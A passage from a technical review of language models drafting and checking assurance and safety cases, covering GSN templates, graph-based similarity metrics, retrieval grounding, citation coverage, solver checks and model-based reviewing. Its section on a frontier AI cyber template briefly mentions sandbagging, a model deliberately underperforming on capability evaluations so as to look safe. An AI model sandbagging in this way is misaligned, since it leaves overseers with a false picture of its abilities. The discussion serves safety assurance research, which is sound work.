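The researchers then asked GPT-4o to recreate this case. With the researchers' artefacts, the template, the rules, the explanation of GSN and the DeepMind example, it averaged 0.82 on cosine similarity, 0.47 on BLEU and 0.39 on string match over five runs. When the prompt only asked for a safety case, it averaged 0.21, 0.01 and 0.01 on the same measures.

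The researchers answer the question in their title, "Are We There Yet?", by proposing a partnership in which people do the hazard analysis and collect the artefacts, and the model quickly assembles the argument. One of their formal questions was whether a model could outperform human experts, but the experiment can't show that because it uses the human-written case as the answer key, so a model can at best reproduce it. The researchers left rating the generated cases by hand for future work.

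GPT-4o also did only the last step, after people had gathered the artefacts, which the paper reports took expertise in several disciplines and a deep knowledge of Apollo. GPT-4o may well have saved time on that last step, but the paper gives no timings, and the step may not take up most of the time.

### Comparing arguments as graphs

The similarity scores so far compare the wording of two cases and take little account of how the elements connect. This is a serious gap because a test report under the wrong goal supports nothing. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, April 2026) reuses data from both research groups and treats each case as a graph, with elements as nodes and arrows as edges. It uses 32 model-written cases from Sivakumar and colleagues' experiments and 185 from Odu and colleagues'. The figure of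 185 matches the total number of GPT-4o runs, including 25 without a template.

| Source of the cases | Mean cosine similarity | Node recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 0.042 | 0.990 | 0.176 |
| Odu and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.753 | 0.503 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude from this that the models recovered most of the human authors' content but connected it differently. They may be right about the connections, but it doesn't follow that the models recovered most of the content, as a small example shows.

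Suppose a human-written argument about the drone's battery has four elements, and a model writes four of its own. A program pairs them up one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

| Human-written element | Model's element | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: the battery has enough charge for the mission | a: the drone can finish its mission on one charge | 0.9 |
| B: the battery holds at least 80 watt-hours | b: the battery is sufficiently charged at take-off | 0.8 |
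| C: the mission uses at most 60 watt-hours | c: the drone complies with relevant standards | 0.1 |
| D: battery monitor reading | d: reading from the battery monitor | 0.9 |

Node recall is the number of matched human elements divided by the total, here 4/4 = 1. Yet the model's output omits how much charge the mission uses, and C and c were paired only because no other elements were left.

Now take the edges. In the human-written argument, A rests on B and C, and B rests on D. In the model's argument, a rests directly on b, c and d. Translated through the pairs, the human edges are a–b, a–c and b–d, and the model's edges are a–b, a–c and a–d. Two of the three agree. Edge precision (the share of the model's edges that are right) and edge recall (the share of the human edges that the model found) are both 2/3. F1 combines the two:

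F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

So edge F1 is also 2/3, or 0.67. One of the two correct edges is the arrow to the irrelevant goal about standards.

Requiring a minimum similarity would fix this. If pairs had to score at least 0.5, C and c would drop out and node recall would fall to 3/4. Among the remaining elements, only a–b would agree, and edge F1 would be 0.5.

The published formula has no such minimum. Similarity can't be negative, so there is always a best matching that pairs as many elements as possible. Node recall therefore depends only on how many elements each side has, and it equals 1 whenever the model wrote at least as many as the human did. The average sizes fit this closely. In the data from Sivakumar and colleagues, human-written cases average 11.5 elements and model-written ones about 16, and node recall is 0.990. In Odu and colleagues' data, the averages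 are about 24 and 17, a ratio of 0.71, and node recall is 0.753. Unless the program did something the paper leaves out, high node recall shows only that the models wrote enough elements, not that they recovered the content.

The cosine scores support the opposite conclusion, but they aren't reliable enough to decide the question either. Ikhwantri and Marijan report a score of 0.042 for what appear to be the same drafts that scored almost 0.9 in the original experiments. The two experiments clearly used different methods to turn text into numbers, even though the measure has the same name in both.

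Ikhwantri and Marijan report that the original datasets contained only the text of the model-written elements, so they had GPT-4o add the links afterwards. The edge F1 scores of 0.176 and 0.503 therefore reflect the links GPT-4o added at least as much as the structure of the original arguments. Any bad pairs from the matching also affect these scores. The printed formulas for edge precision and edge recall are identical, but the reported values differ, so one formula is presumably a misprint.

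Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained graph neural networks, which represent each element by its own text and that of its neighbours, to tell human-written cases from model-written ones. The headline result is an F1 of about 0.94, and the best models reached 0.98. The test set has 11 human-written graphs and 61 model-written ones, which makes these scores less impressive. A program that labelled everything as model-written would have a precision of 61/72 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.92.

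The best classifiers reached 97% accuracy, against 85% for the trivial rule. But 39 of the 46 human-written graphs in the collection come from a single set of drone safety cases, which contains no model-written cases, so a classifier could do well by recognising that set. Ikhwantri and Marijan also found that the classifiers relied more on the elements than on the links, and they acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up traces of the prompt that generated the links. They propose using the classifier to flag cases for closer inspection, and say it doesn't measure quality.

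There is some evidence that model-written arguments connect their elements differently from human-written ones, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A cleaner test would keep the links from the model's original output and have people decide which elements of the two arguments correspond.

### Templates for frontier AI

Researchers have also begun writing templates for frontier AI, with blanks that are harder to fill. The most detailed one, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), covers cyberattacks. It is an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it couldn't do the harm even without safeguards.

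The argument, written in Claims-Arguments-Evidence, splits the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into one claim about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a computer system. The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next attacker up. The lowest level of the argument contains the evaluation results, along with evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability (elicitation) and that the model wasn't deliberately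 underperforming (sandbagging).

A language model with access to the developer's evaluation reports could fill in some of the template, but for most of the blanks, the reports contain only part of what the argument needs.

| Blank | What a report could supply | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Published attack scenarios | Whether the list includes the easiest ways to cause harm |
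| Proxy tasks | Names and descriptions of the exercises | Whether a model that fails them would also fail to help in a real attack |
| Thresholds | Scores of human participants, if anybody has tested them | Whether those people resemble real attackers |
| Evaluation results | Scores, settings and number of runs | Whether errors in the evaluation could have changed the result |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and fine-tuning that evaluators tried | Whether they tried hard enough |
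| Novel attacks | Monitoring and emergency procedures | Whether the developer would really withdraw a product from the market |

Goemans and colleagues direct many of their defeaters at the judgements in the last column. For instance, because the company wants to release the model, evaluators might choose tasks it does badly on. Each step of the template also has a side-claim that the list is complete, and several of these side-claims are assumptions without evidence. One is that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways an evaluation can miss a capability. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for such cases. A language model could fill in the rest of the template perfectly without resolving that uncertainty.

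Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a more general set of templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring gaps. Safety cases often claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe. They often leave out how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore want every filled template to state its comparator or threshold, its standards for evidence and the changes that would require a new assessment.

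One of Lee and colleagues' claim types reads roughly "system X is at least as safe as the previous version Y on relevant misuse benchmarks". A model could take the names, versions, dates and scores from evaluation reports, which would improve on many of the cases in the review. Deciding which benchmarks are relevant, or whether version Y was safe enough to be worth matching, is a separate task. Lee and colleagues also outline a "builder" that would automate filling in the factual details by importing the results of risk assessments and tests and updating the case after each round.

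A literature search found no test of a language model filling in the cyber template or the templates of Lee and colleagues. The closest evidence is the Apollo study, in which people had already prepared the artefacts.

### When the template doesn't fit

All the template experiments above paired each system with a template that somebody had already used or adapted for it. None of them tested whether a model given an unsuitable template would flag the mismatch. An unsuitable template is the more worrying case in practice, because a model can fill it in as fluently as a suitable one.

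The cyber template, for example, works only for a model that lacks the dangerous capability. If a model has it, the developer needs a different argument, such as one that the safeguards will hold. But if the evaluators elicited the capability badly and the scores came out low, the scores would still go into the right blanks, the arrows would be in order, and the finished case would look just like one for a model that lacks the capability. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model that refuses dangerous requests because of its training and one that sits behind a filter. The two need different arguments and evidence, but a sentence like "the system refuses such requests" could go into either template.

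The human-written Apollo case has several problems of this kind. It uses only three of the six AMLAS stages, leaving out training data, model training and verification, which are major omissions in a safety case for a machine-learning component. It requires the average error in predicted positions to stay within one millimetre, which is unrealistic for predicting traffic. It assumes that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that all obstacles act independently, although drivers react to each other. AMLAS calls for a log of erroneous behaviour at the deployment stage, but the researchers left it out, assuming there was none to record. Two reviewers still gave the first draft an average of 1.28 on a scale where 1 is the best mark, and GPT-4o's scores depended on how closely it reproduced the refined version.

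People who write templates usually acknowledge the templates' limits. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. That caution is easy to forget once a model has filled the blanks with product names and test scores. A safety case covers one application in one environment, according to the definition that Feakins and colleagues quote, but a template is deliberately drawn from others. The engineer can defend the choice of template in a GSN justification attached to the strategy. It would make sense to write that justification before the model fills in anything, while the gaps are still easy to see.

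## Tying generated claims to project documents

A model that writes from general knowledge can cite evidence that nobody gave it, as GPT-4 did with the X-ray scanner's compliance certificates. If an engineer asks it to argue that the drone's battery is sufficient, it may cite a calibration record for the battery monitor because arguments of this kind usually do. The argument would have the same structure whether or not the company has that record.

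General knowledge helps a model least when it has to decide what evidence there is. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) had thirteen models write arguments from the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For the same requirement, the number of subclaims differed between models by 0.24 on average, while the number of evidence items differed by 2.9. These are only counts, but they suggest that the models had much less information to base the evidence on.

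The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the project's documents into passages, called chunks, and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It converts a search query the same way, finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then base its text on those chunks and cite their source documents. In an agentic version, the model generates its own queries and can search again based on the results.

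Few researchers have tried to tie generated claims in assurance arguments to project documents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Fourteen were about assurance cases and defeaters, and only two of those relied mainly on retrieval.

### From a legal requirement to an argument

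In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (August 2026), Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues built an agentic system for the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. They tried it on PATROLIoT, a Catalink product that uses sensors and a camera to monitor rural areas for wildfires. The Act doesn't class PATROLIoT as "important" or "critical", so Catalink itself has to assess the product. For a small company with no compliance staff, much of that work is finding the relevant facts in design documents, test reports and internal records.

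The system works as follows:

1. A program splits the documents into chunks of 3,000 characters, with an overlap of 500 characters between neighbours, and indexes their embeddings.
2. The agent, which runs on the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, receives one CRA requirement and a product summary of under 1,800 characters. The summary covers such things as the operating system, communication protocols and security features.
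3. The agent searches the index and refines its queries as it reads the results. It can search by meaning, require an exact keyword, or limit the search to certain file names.
4. When the agent decides that it has enough supporting information, it writes a Claims-Arguments-Evidence tree. The top claim carries the requirement's identifier, and each piece of evidence has a description, a confidence score and a field for its source.

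The researchers ran all of this locally, so Catalink's documents never went to an outside service. The generated cases are confidential, but an invented fragment shows the format:

- Claim: Catalink deals with vulnerabilities in PATROLIoT promptly.
  - Argument: both subclaims must hold.
    - Subclaim: Catalink scans each firmware release for known vulnerabilities.
      - Evidence: vulnerability scan of the current release. Source: scan-report.pdf.
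    - Subclaim: devices in the field receive security updates.
      - Evidence: description of the update mechanism. Source: none.

### What citation coverage measures

The agent wrote 70 cases for seven requirements, or about ten per requirement. They contain 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 refer to a document. The researchers call this share citation coverage:

citation coverage = evidence items with a document reference ÷ all evidence items = 307/356 = 86.2%

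The invented fragment would score 1/2. Coverage measures traceability, meaning whether a reader knows where to look for the evidence. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the evidence is correct. The scan report would count towards coverage even if it listed forty unpatched vulnerabilities.

The 307 references point to only 42 distinct sources. This much reuse could be legitimate, because about ten cases argue for each requirement and one document can support several claims. But only 22 of the 42 source names include a file extension. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent record-keeping, which is plausible, but they don't report checking that the other 20 names belong to real documents.

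They also treat the 49 pieces of evidence without a source as a sign of gaps in Catalink's documentation. Some probably do reflect gaps, but others may be documents the agent failed to find or evidence the model made up. Catalink would need to know which, because writing a new document won't help if one already exists.

### A checker trained on the agent's own arguments

The researchers also trained an entailment checker, a small model that tests whether one text supports another. It is an alternative to having a large model review the assurance case or translating the case into formal logic.

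The researchers built training pairs from the generated cases. For each link in a tree, the lower element and the claim above it formed a positive pair. The researchers made negative pairs by matching an element with a claim it wasn't linked to. In the fragment above, the scan report and "Catalink scans each firmware release" would be a positive pair, and the scan report and "devices in the field receive security updates" would be a negative one. Forty cases produced about 2,700 pairs, or 4,200 in a version that included the intermediate steps of the argument. The researchers used these pairs to train BERT, the model used for some of the earlier similarity scores.

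They tested the checker on an independent auditor's records for PATROLIoT, covering three requirements that were absent from the training data.

| Training data for BERT | Accuracy with intermediate steps (30 pairs) | Accuracy without them (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from the retrieval agent | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Pairs written without product documents | 0.70 | not reported |
| Real audit records | 0.53 | 0.54 |

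The headline figure of 0.88 is 21 correct answers out of 24. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.96. The apparent benefit of training on grounded cases, 0.83 against 0.70, is a difference of four pairs.

The training data has problems that a larger test set wouldn't fix. The researchers labelled every link the agent wrote as a good inference, including any bad ones. The negative pairs use unrelated claims, so the checker may learn mostly to recognise a change of subject. An engineer needs help spotting relevant evidence that doesn't support the claim. For example, the log of the drone's 85 watt-hour flight is relevant to the claim about demand but contradicts it.

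When the checker assesses a generated case, it also reads the agent's description of the evidence, not the document itself. If the agent described a bad scan report as "scan confirming that the firmware is secure", the checker could not detect the error. Ikhwantri and colleagues say they test whether the generated text is consistent, not whether the underlying evidence is correct.

The study's other headline figure, a plausibility score of 3.06 out of 5, rates explanations of BERT's decisions, not the assurance cases. PATROLIoT's product owner looked at 60 decisions by BERT and a second model, with the most influential words highlighted, and rated whether those words justified and explained each decision. The score is the average for BERT without intermediate steps.

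The product owner judged only 41.7% of BERT's decisions in that setting to be technically correct, and 50% with intermediate steps. These figures are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.88, although the samples were small and the product owner could also answer "unsure". The product owner is a co-author of the paper, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the ratings in the system's favour.

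### Claims with no source

A model with retrieval can still write claims that appear in none of the documents. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested a Microsoft drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory, using GPT-4o and the design documents for a reactor test facility. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool's draft gave a limit of 10,500, which no source document supports.

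GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct figure when the researchers used them as chatbots. A newer model may well make this mistake less often. But the chatbots also handled documents differently from the Microsoft tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

A system can make some missing evidence visible by requiring the model to mark it. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear did this for the safety analysis report of a small research reactor at Idaho State University. Their system had about 140 documents, and it inserted a marker wherever the retrieved passages didn't cover a required topic. The first draft had 201 markers in 28 of the 47 sections that the model wrote. A human author might have obscured the same gaps with fluent prose. The researchers attribute the gaps to missing documents, but the system would also insert a marker if its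 search missed a relevant passage in the documents it had.

### Sources that don't support the claim

The same system described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned the regulator's general guidance for other types of reactor, so the model had a real document to draw on, but not one that applied to this reactor.

Mandelli and colleagues included an automatic check that flags a sentence if its similarity to every retrieved passage is below 0.30. The check would probably miss this error, because a sentence based on the wrong guidance will closely resemble that guidance. The researchers found the mistake when they reviewed the draft, and fixed it by directing the search towards the reactor's own fuel specifications. Training may also help. *Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software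 assessments* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on examples that mix relevant documents with distractors, which made its assessments 7% more correct.

In other kinds of writing, models often cite sources that do not support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web sources. For the frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them, depending on the model, a problem that citation coverage would not have detected.

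More searching made the reports less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model judged whether the facts were supported, and a company's files may be easier to work with than the web. Still, coverage of 86.2% is compatible with a much lower rate of support.

Some of these errors arise when a system combines documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three research systems in which several agents pass information to each other. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled outputs, compared with 17% to 93% for the other agents. For an assurance case, it would make sense to tie each piece of evidence to one document and to check most carefully the claims that combine several.

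### Adverse documents that the search never finds

Suppose the drone project's files include the log of the flight that used 85 watt-hours. An agent searches for evidence that the mission uses at most 60 watt-hours, finds the logs of several good test flights and stops. Because every piece of evidence has a source that supports it, the argument would have perfect citation coverage and could pass even a perfect entailment check, although the claim about the mission's energy use is false.

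The CRA agent seems prone to this because it searches until it has enough *supporting* information. Ikhwantri and colleagues had the independent auditor's list of gaps for the same product and could have tested whether the generated cases mentioned those gaps, but they report using the audit records only to train and test checkers.

The closest measurements of missed documents come from other fields. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model answered 63 research questions from a collection that contained all the reference papers. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 0.45 to 0.58. The model still cited only about 40% of the reference papers, mostly because the search had missed the others, a problem the longer excerpts did not fix.

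For offshore wind maintenance, *RAGuard* reports that ordinary retrieval found almost none of the relevant safety documents. Reserving a share of the search results for safety documents raised the proportion found to more than 50%. An assurance agent could similarly run a separate search under every claim for failed tests, complaints and open defects.

However, finding the adverse document may not be enough. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes research agents that adopted the conclusion of a single plausible but false document, sometimes after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

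### A framework for medical devices

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a basic unit called the "source-linked safety item", which joins each generated claim to its sources and their versions, the reasoning, any assumptions, and a history of reviews and changes.

Their example is an infusion pump whose new software changes how it detects a blockage and when it sounds the alarm. The system would retrieve the alarm timing requirement, an earlier failure analysis, a test of the alarm's delay and a complaint about a delayed response. From these, the model might propose that a late alarm could leave a patient with too little medication without anyone noticing. The item would record the assumption that staff rely on the alarm and note that the sources need checking for low flow rates. An expert might then merge the item with an existing hazard and write down why. If the alarm requirement changed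 again, the system would find the item and send it back for review.

This design addresses several of the problems above. The documents it collects include complaints, so it is more likely to find adverse evidence, and version numbers help reviewers notice when a claim rests on an outdated requirement. The paper reports no experimental results, but the researchers plan to build and test the design in a project called MedSafe.

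The proposed evaluation would compare prompting alone, prompting with retrieval, and the full framework on device cases that are new or not public. Experts would rate whether the source evidence directly supports, partially supports, doesn't support or contradicts each claim, which citation coverage doesn't measure. The test for missing items would count how many of the hazards and other items in an expert analysis the system also finds. That count wouldn't reveal the missing complaint about the alarm if the experts had overlooked it too.

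## Checking whether an argument is sound

An argument can fail in its inferences or in its premises. In the drone example, the step from the two subgoals to the top goal is valid even if the battery is flat. The argument is sound only if the battery holds 80 watt-hours, and nobody can establish that just by studying the argument.

*Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) counts each reasoning step as a premise too, so its basic validity check tests only whether the parts of the argument connect. An argument can pass this check even if a step in the middle makes no sense.

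Researchers have tried two ways to make software check more than this. One is to translate the argument into logic and run a solver, which can determine whether a step follows from its premises as written. The other is to have a language model read the case as a human reviewer would and comment on both premises and inferences, though its comments don't establish whether either are correct.

### Testing a step with a solver

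Rushby (2014) argues in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation* that the reasoning in an assurance case should approach the standard of a mathematical proof, even if the evidence it starts from is equivocal. But engineers rarely write proofs, and most don't know the notation. In *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du describe a program that tries to address this by having a language model draft the formulas.

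Each claim in Trusta has a formula as well as its English text. The program takes a claim together with the claims or evidence directly below it, and asks a solver whether the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. For the battery, the solver would receive:

supply ≥ 80 and demand ≤ 60 and not (supply > demand)

No values satisfy all three conditions, so the step is valid. Chen and colleagues call such a step "sound", but the test doesn't check whether the premises are true. If the engineer changed the limit on demand to 90, the solver could return supply = 80 and demand = 85 as a counterexample, which shows the engineer how the step can fail.

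An argument with contradictory premises also passes this test. If one subgoal puts the charge at 80 watt-hours or more and another puts it at 50 or less, no values satisfy both, so the solver will never find a counterexample, whatever the conclusion is. An engineer should therefore also use the solver to check that the premises can all be true together.

Trusta uses several solvers because no single one handles every kind of claim. Z3 handles arithmetic and MONA handles sets. A small interpreter for Prolog, a logic programming language, can test rules such as "nobody may approve their own code" against a list of who wrote and who approved each change.

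The main example is a driverless warehouse vehicle that has to stop for obstacles. It travels at up to 1 metre per second, brakes at a rate of at least 0.18 metres per second squared, reacts within 0.1 seconds and detects obstacles 3 metres away. The solver found a counterexample in which the vehicle had a speed of −2 metres per second and needed 8 metres to stop. The formula allowed this because it capped the speed at 1 but set no lower limit. Once the engineers required a positive speed, the solver reported no errors. At full speed with the weakest braking, the vehicle stops after about 2.88 metres, leaving about 12 centimetres to spare.

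That counterexample exposed a fault in the formula more than a danger in the warehouse. The argument itself had a more serious omission. GPT-4 had broken the top goal down into 23 subgoals and 13 pieces of evidence in under two minutes, but none of them dealt with the goods on top of the vehicle, which can slide off if it brakes too hard. Chen and colleagues noticed this and added a subgoal. The solver couldn't have found the omission because it only tests the claims it receives.

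The formulas also needed a lot of correction. GPT-3.5 translated twenty claims from this case, and Chen and colleagues judged thirteen of the translations logically right. Only eight of those thirteen had variable names that the solver could use unchanged. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote "cargo_mass" where the other formulas used "mass", and a solver treats the two names as unrelated quantities. GPT-3.5 also translated a maximum acceleration of 0.5 as an acceleration of exactly 0.5.

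GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Its worst failures were on the broadest claims, which are difficult partly because of their English wording. It translated "Able to decelerate to a standstill before impact" into a condition on times. That is reasonable by itself, but it doesn't connect to the other premises, which give distances and speeds. For the top goal, that the vehicle "can stop safely", Chen and colleagues found no precise formula. They suggest marking such claims as true or false. The solver can then confirm that both subgoals hold, but a person has to decide whether stopping in time and keeping the goods in place amount to stopping safely.

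Chen and colleagues evaluated the formal checking only on this case. They also report that Trusta found subtle issues in more than a dozen industrial projects, but they don't say how many it found or missed.

### Giving the solver rules about words

Most claims in assurance cases contain no numbers. *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023) splits each of these claims into an object, a property and an environment. Its example is an argument to persuade a father to let his teenage son ride to a football game in Tim's car. In the claim "Tim is a safe driver in the US", the object is Tim, the property is being a safe driver and the environment is the US.

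A program then turns the whole case into logic. The top claim becomes a query, each argument step becomes a rule, and each piece of evidence becomes a fact. In simplified form:

```
safe_driver(tim) if good_habits(tim) and no_accidents(tim)
good_habits(tim)      (from testimonials)
no_accidents(tim)     (from the driving record)
```

The solver s(CASP) works backwards from the query, looking for rules and facts that would prove it. If it succeeds, it prints the chain of reasons. If it fails, the engineer can query the negation of the top claim to find out why. The cause may be a missing subclaim or an unresolved defeater.

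A solver can catch a conflict between two claims only if someone has written a rule for it. For example, it treats "good driver" and "bad driver" as two different labels, so Tim can have both unless someone adds a rule that they conflict. With that rule, the solver will catch the conflict wherever it occurs, which could save a lot of reading in a 500-page case.

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) add similar rules for missing support and apply them to ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. One rule requires the argument to show that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous (has no unacceptable side effects). If the argument doesn't establish that the software is innocuous, the solver reports that property as missing. Another rule requires every assessment of the system to be finished,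 and the solver used it to find a security assessment that the case didn't mark as complete.

Murugesan and colleagues call this last check "completeness", but it covers only the objects, properties and environments that the author listed. If the author lists three assessments and the drone needs a fourth, the solver won't report that the fourth is missing.

The language model has a small role. It reads the English text of each claim and fills in the object, property and environment, which engineers otherwise type by hand. The 2024 paper describes this support as limited and gives no accuracy figures. It reports positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but gives no count of the real faults the solver found or missed.

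The paper's driving example suggests how the solver could miss a fault. A testimonial praises Tim's driving but also mentions a minor accident that never reached the official record, which contradicts the claim that Tim has had no accidents. The solver can detect this only if the logic program includes the accident as a fact. If a person or a model reduces the testimonial to "good driving habits", the program will be consistent.

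### Building arguments from stated theories

Writing these rules again for every system would be a lot of work. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose keeping general reasoning in separate "theories", such as a theory of when static analysis is good evidence. A theory is a template with a justification and a list of known defeaters. Anyone who applies it must supply the evidence it requires, and either refute each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Experts can examine the theory once, and other people can then reuse it.

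Varadarajan and colleagues describe a tool, the Synthesis Assistant, that puts theories together into a whole argument. It needs five inputs:

- the top claim, in formal language;
- a description of the system and its documents;
- the theories;
- possible defeaters;
- the available evidence.

The tool uses the theories as rules for breaking down the top claim, and produces a Claims-Arguments-Evidence diagram with a prose summary. It assembles the argument using logical rules rather than a language model, so it shouldn't add a reasoning step that none of its theories contains. But a bad theory, or a good one applied to the wrong system, will still produce a bad argument.

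According to Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, the Synthesis Assistant also checks for evidence and components that the argument never uses. This could help engineers notice adverse documents that a retrieval agent leaves out. If somebody had entered the log of the drone's 85 watt-hour flight as evidence but the argument used only the good flights, the log would appear as unused. An engineer would still have to open the log to find out why it mattered.

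Varadarajan and colleagues also constructed an example where the evidence changes. A programmer adds log4j, a software library with a known vulnerability, to a product. An automatic analysis of the code then fails a security check, and the Synthesis Assistant writes a small counter-argument and attaches it to the claim that no longer holds. Here the premise rests on a test that reruns whenever the code changes, which is better than citing an old report, but this works only for premises that a program can test. The example shows the mechanism but does not measure how often it would catch a real problem.

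Bloomfield expects reviewers of such cases to concentrate on whether the theories are right and apply to the system, and calls the rest "knitting". The slides list doubts about this, including that theories are hard to understand and that the approach relies on formal claims, while most existing claims are in English.

### Losses in translation

To test how well a language model could formalise such claims, Bloomfield gave 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases to Gemini Pro. The model had to turn each claim into a triple of subject, verb and object. For instance, "The battery monitor is calibrated" would become something like (battery monitor, is, calibrated). Gemini then translated each triple back into English, and Bloomfield compared the result with the original claim.

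| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Meaning preserved, with minor differences | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

Simple statements were mostly kept, but qualifications were often dropped. In one claim, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Another claim lost "internal and external" from "internal and external non-nominal conditions", so an argument that dealt only with internal faults might seem to support it.

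In the drone argument, the subgoal on demand is that the mission *as planned* uses at most 60 watt-hours. If a translation dropped "as planned", the subgoal would seem to cover diversions too. The solver would accept the step to the top goal, and the formal version would lack the words that might have made a reader think of a missed waypoint.

An error rate of 13% is too high for a proof. At that rate, a case with forty claims would contain about five altered ones, and a solver would process them as if they were what the author meant. The true rate may be higher, because translating back into English can hide an error in the first translation.

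Bloomfield illustrates this with the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. Suppose the author meant that somebody had performed the assessment, but the model wrote a triple meaning that the assessment is adequate. Translating that triple back into English faithfully reproduces the mistake, and someone comparing the result with the original phrase could easily take "adequate" as a harmless way of completing it. The match between the triple and the new sentence is evidence only about the translation from triple to English. Somebody who knows what the author meant needs to check the translation from the original phrase to the triple.

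Bloomfield recommends picking out incomplete sentences before translation, forbidding abbreviations that aren't in the original, and using richer formats than triples. The environment field that Murugesan and colleagues use could at least hold "as planned". A claim that is hard to translate may also be unclear to human readers, so some failures could be useful warnings. The test dates from March 2025, and newer models would probably keep more of the detail, but no model can recover a verb the author left out.

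### A language model as reviewer

Yu and colleagues skip the translation and have the model review the whole case in English. Their review is broader than the entailment check in the previous section, which covered one link at a time. Their four criteria (comprehension, correct form, clarity and criticism) come from the GSN review procedure.

They wrote these criteria as predicates, so that a review would look something like this:

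```
Issue(G3, "Overinfusion is mitigated")
Description(1, G3, "no evidence shows how")
Suggest(1, G3, "add test results for the pump")
```

These predicates work like a form that requires the reviewer to state where a problem is, what it is and how to fix it. Despite their appearance, they don't prove anything, because no solver runs them.

The researchers used four human-written cases: a system that keeps a car in its lane (76 elements), the Baidu Apollo prediction component (38), the pump for painkillers (27) and the instant-messaging server (24). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each case against each criterion with three different prompts. The first was plain, the second added the predicates and step-by-step instructions, and the third also added an example of a human review. The researchers ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

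Yu and colleagues had no list of the real faults in these cases to score the reviews against, so one of them rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. Informativeness measures how concrete the review's explanations are, coherence measures how free it is of invented content, and usefulness measures how much it would help the people writing the case. The table averages the ratings over the four criteria.

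| Model | Overall, plain prompt | Overall, full prompt | Informativeness, full prompt | Coherence, full prompt | Usefulness, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 |

DeepSeek-R1 came first and GPT-4.1 second. Gemini and GPT-4o performed about equally well with the full prompt, but Gemini did better with the plain prompt. All four models are old now, so their ranking matters less than the pattern across the columns.

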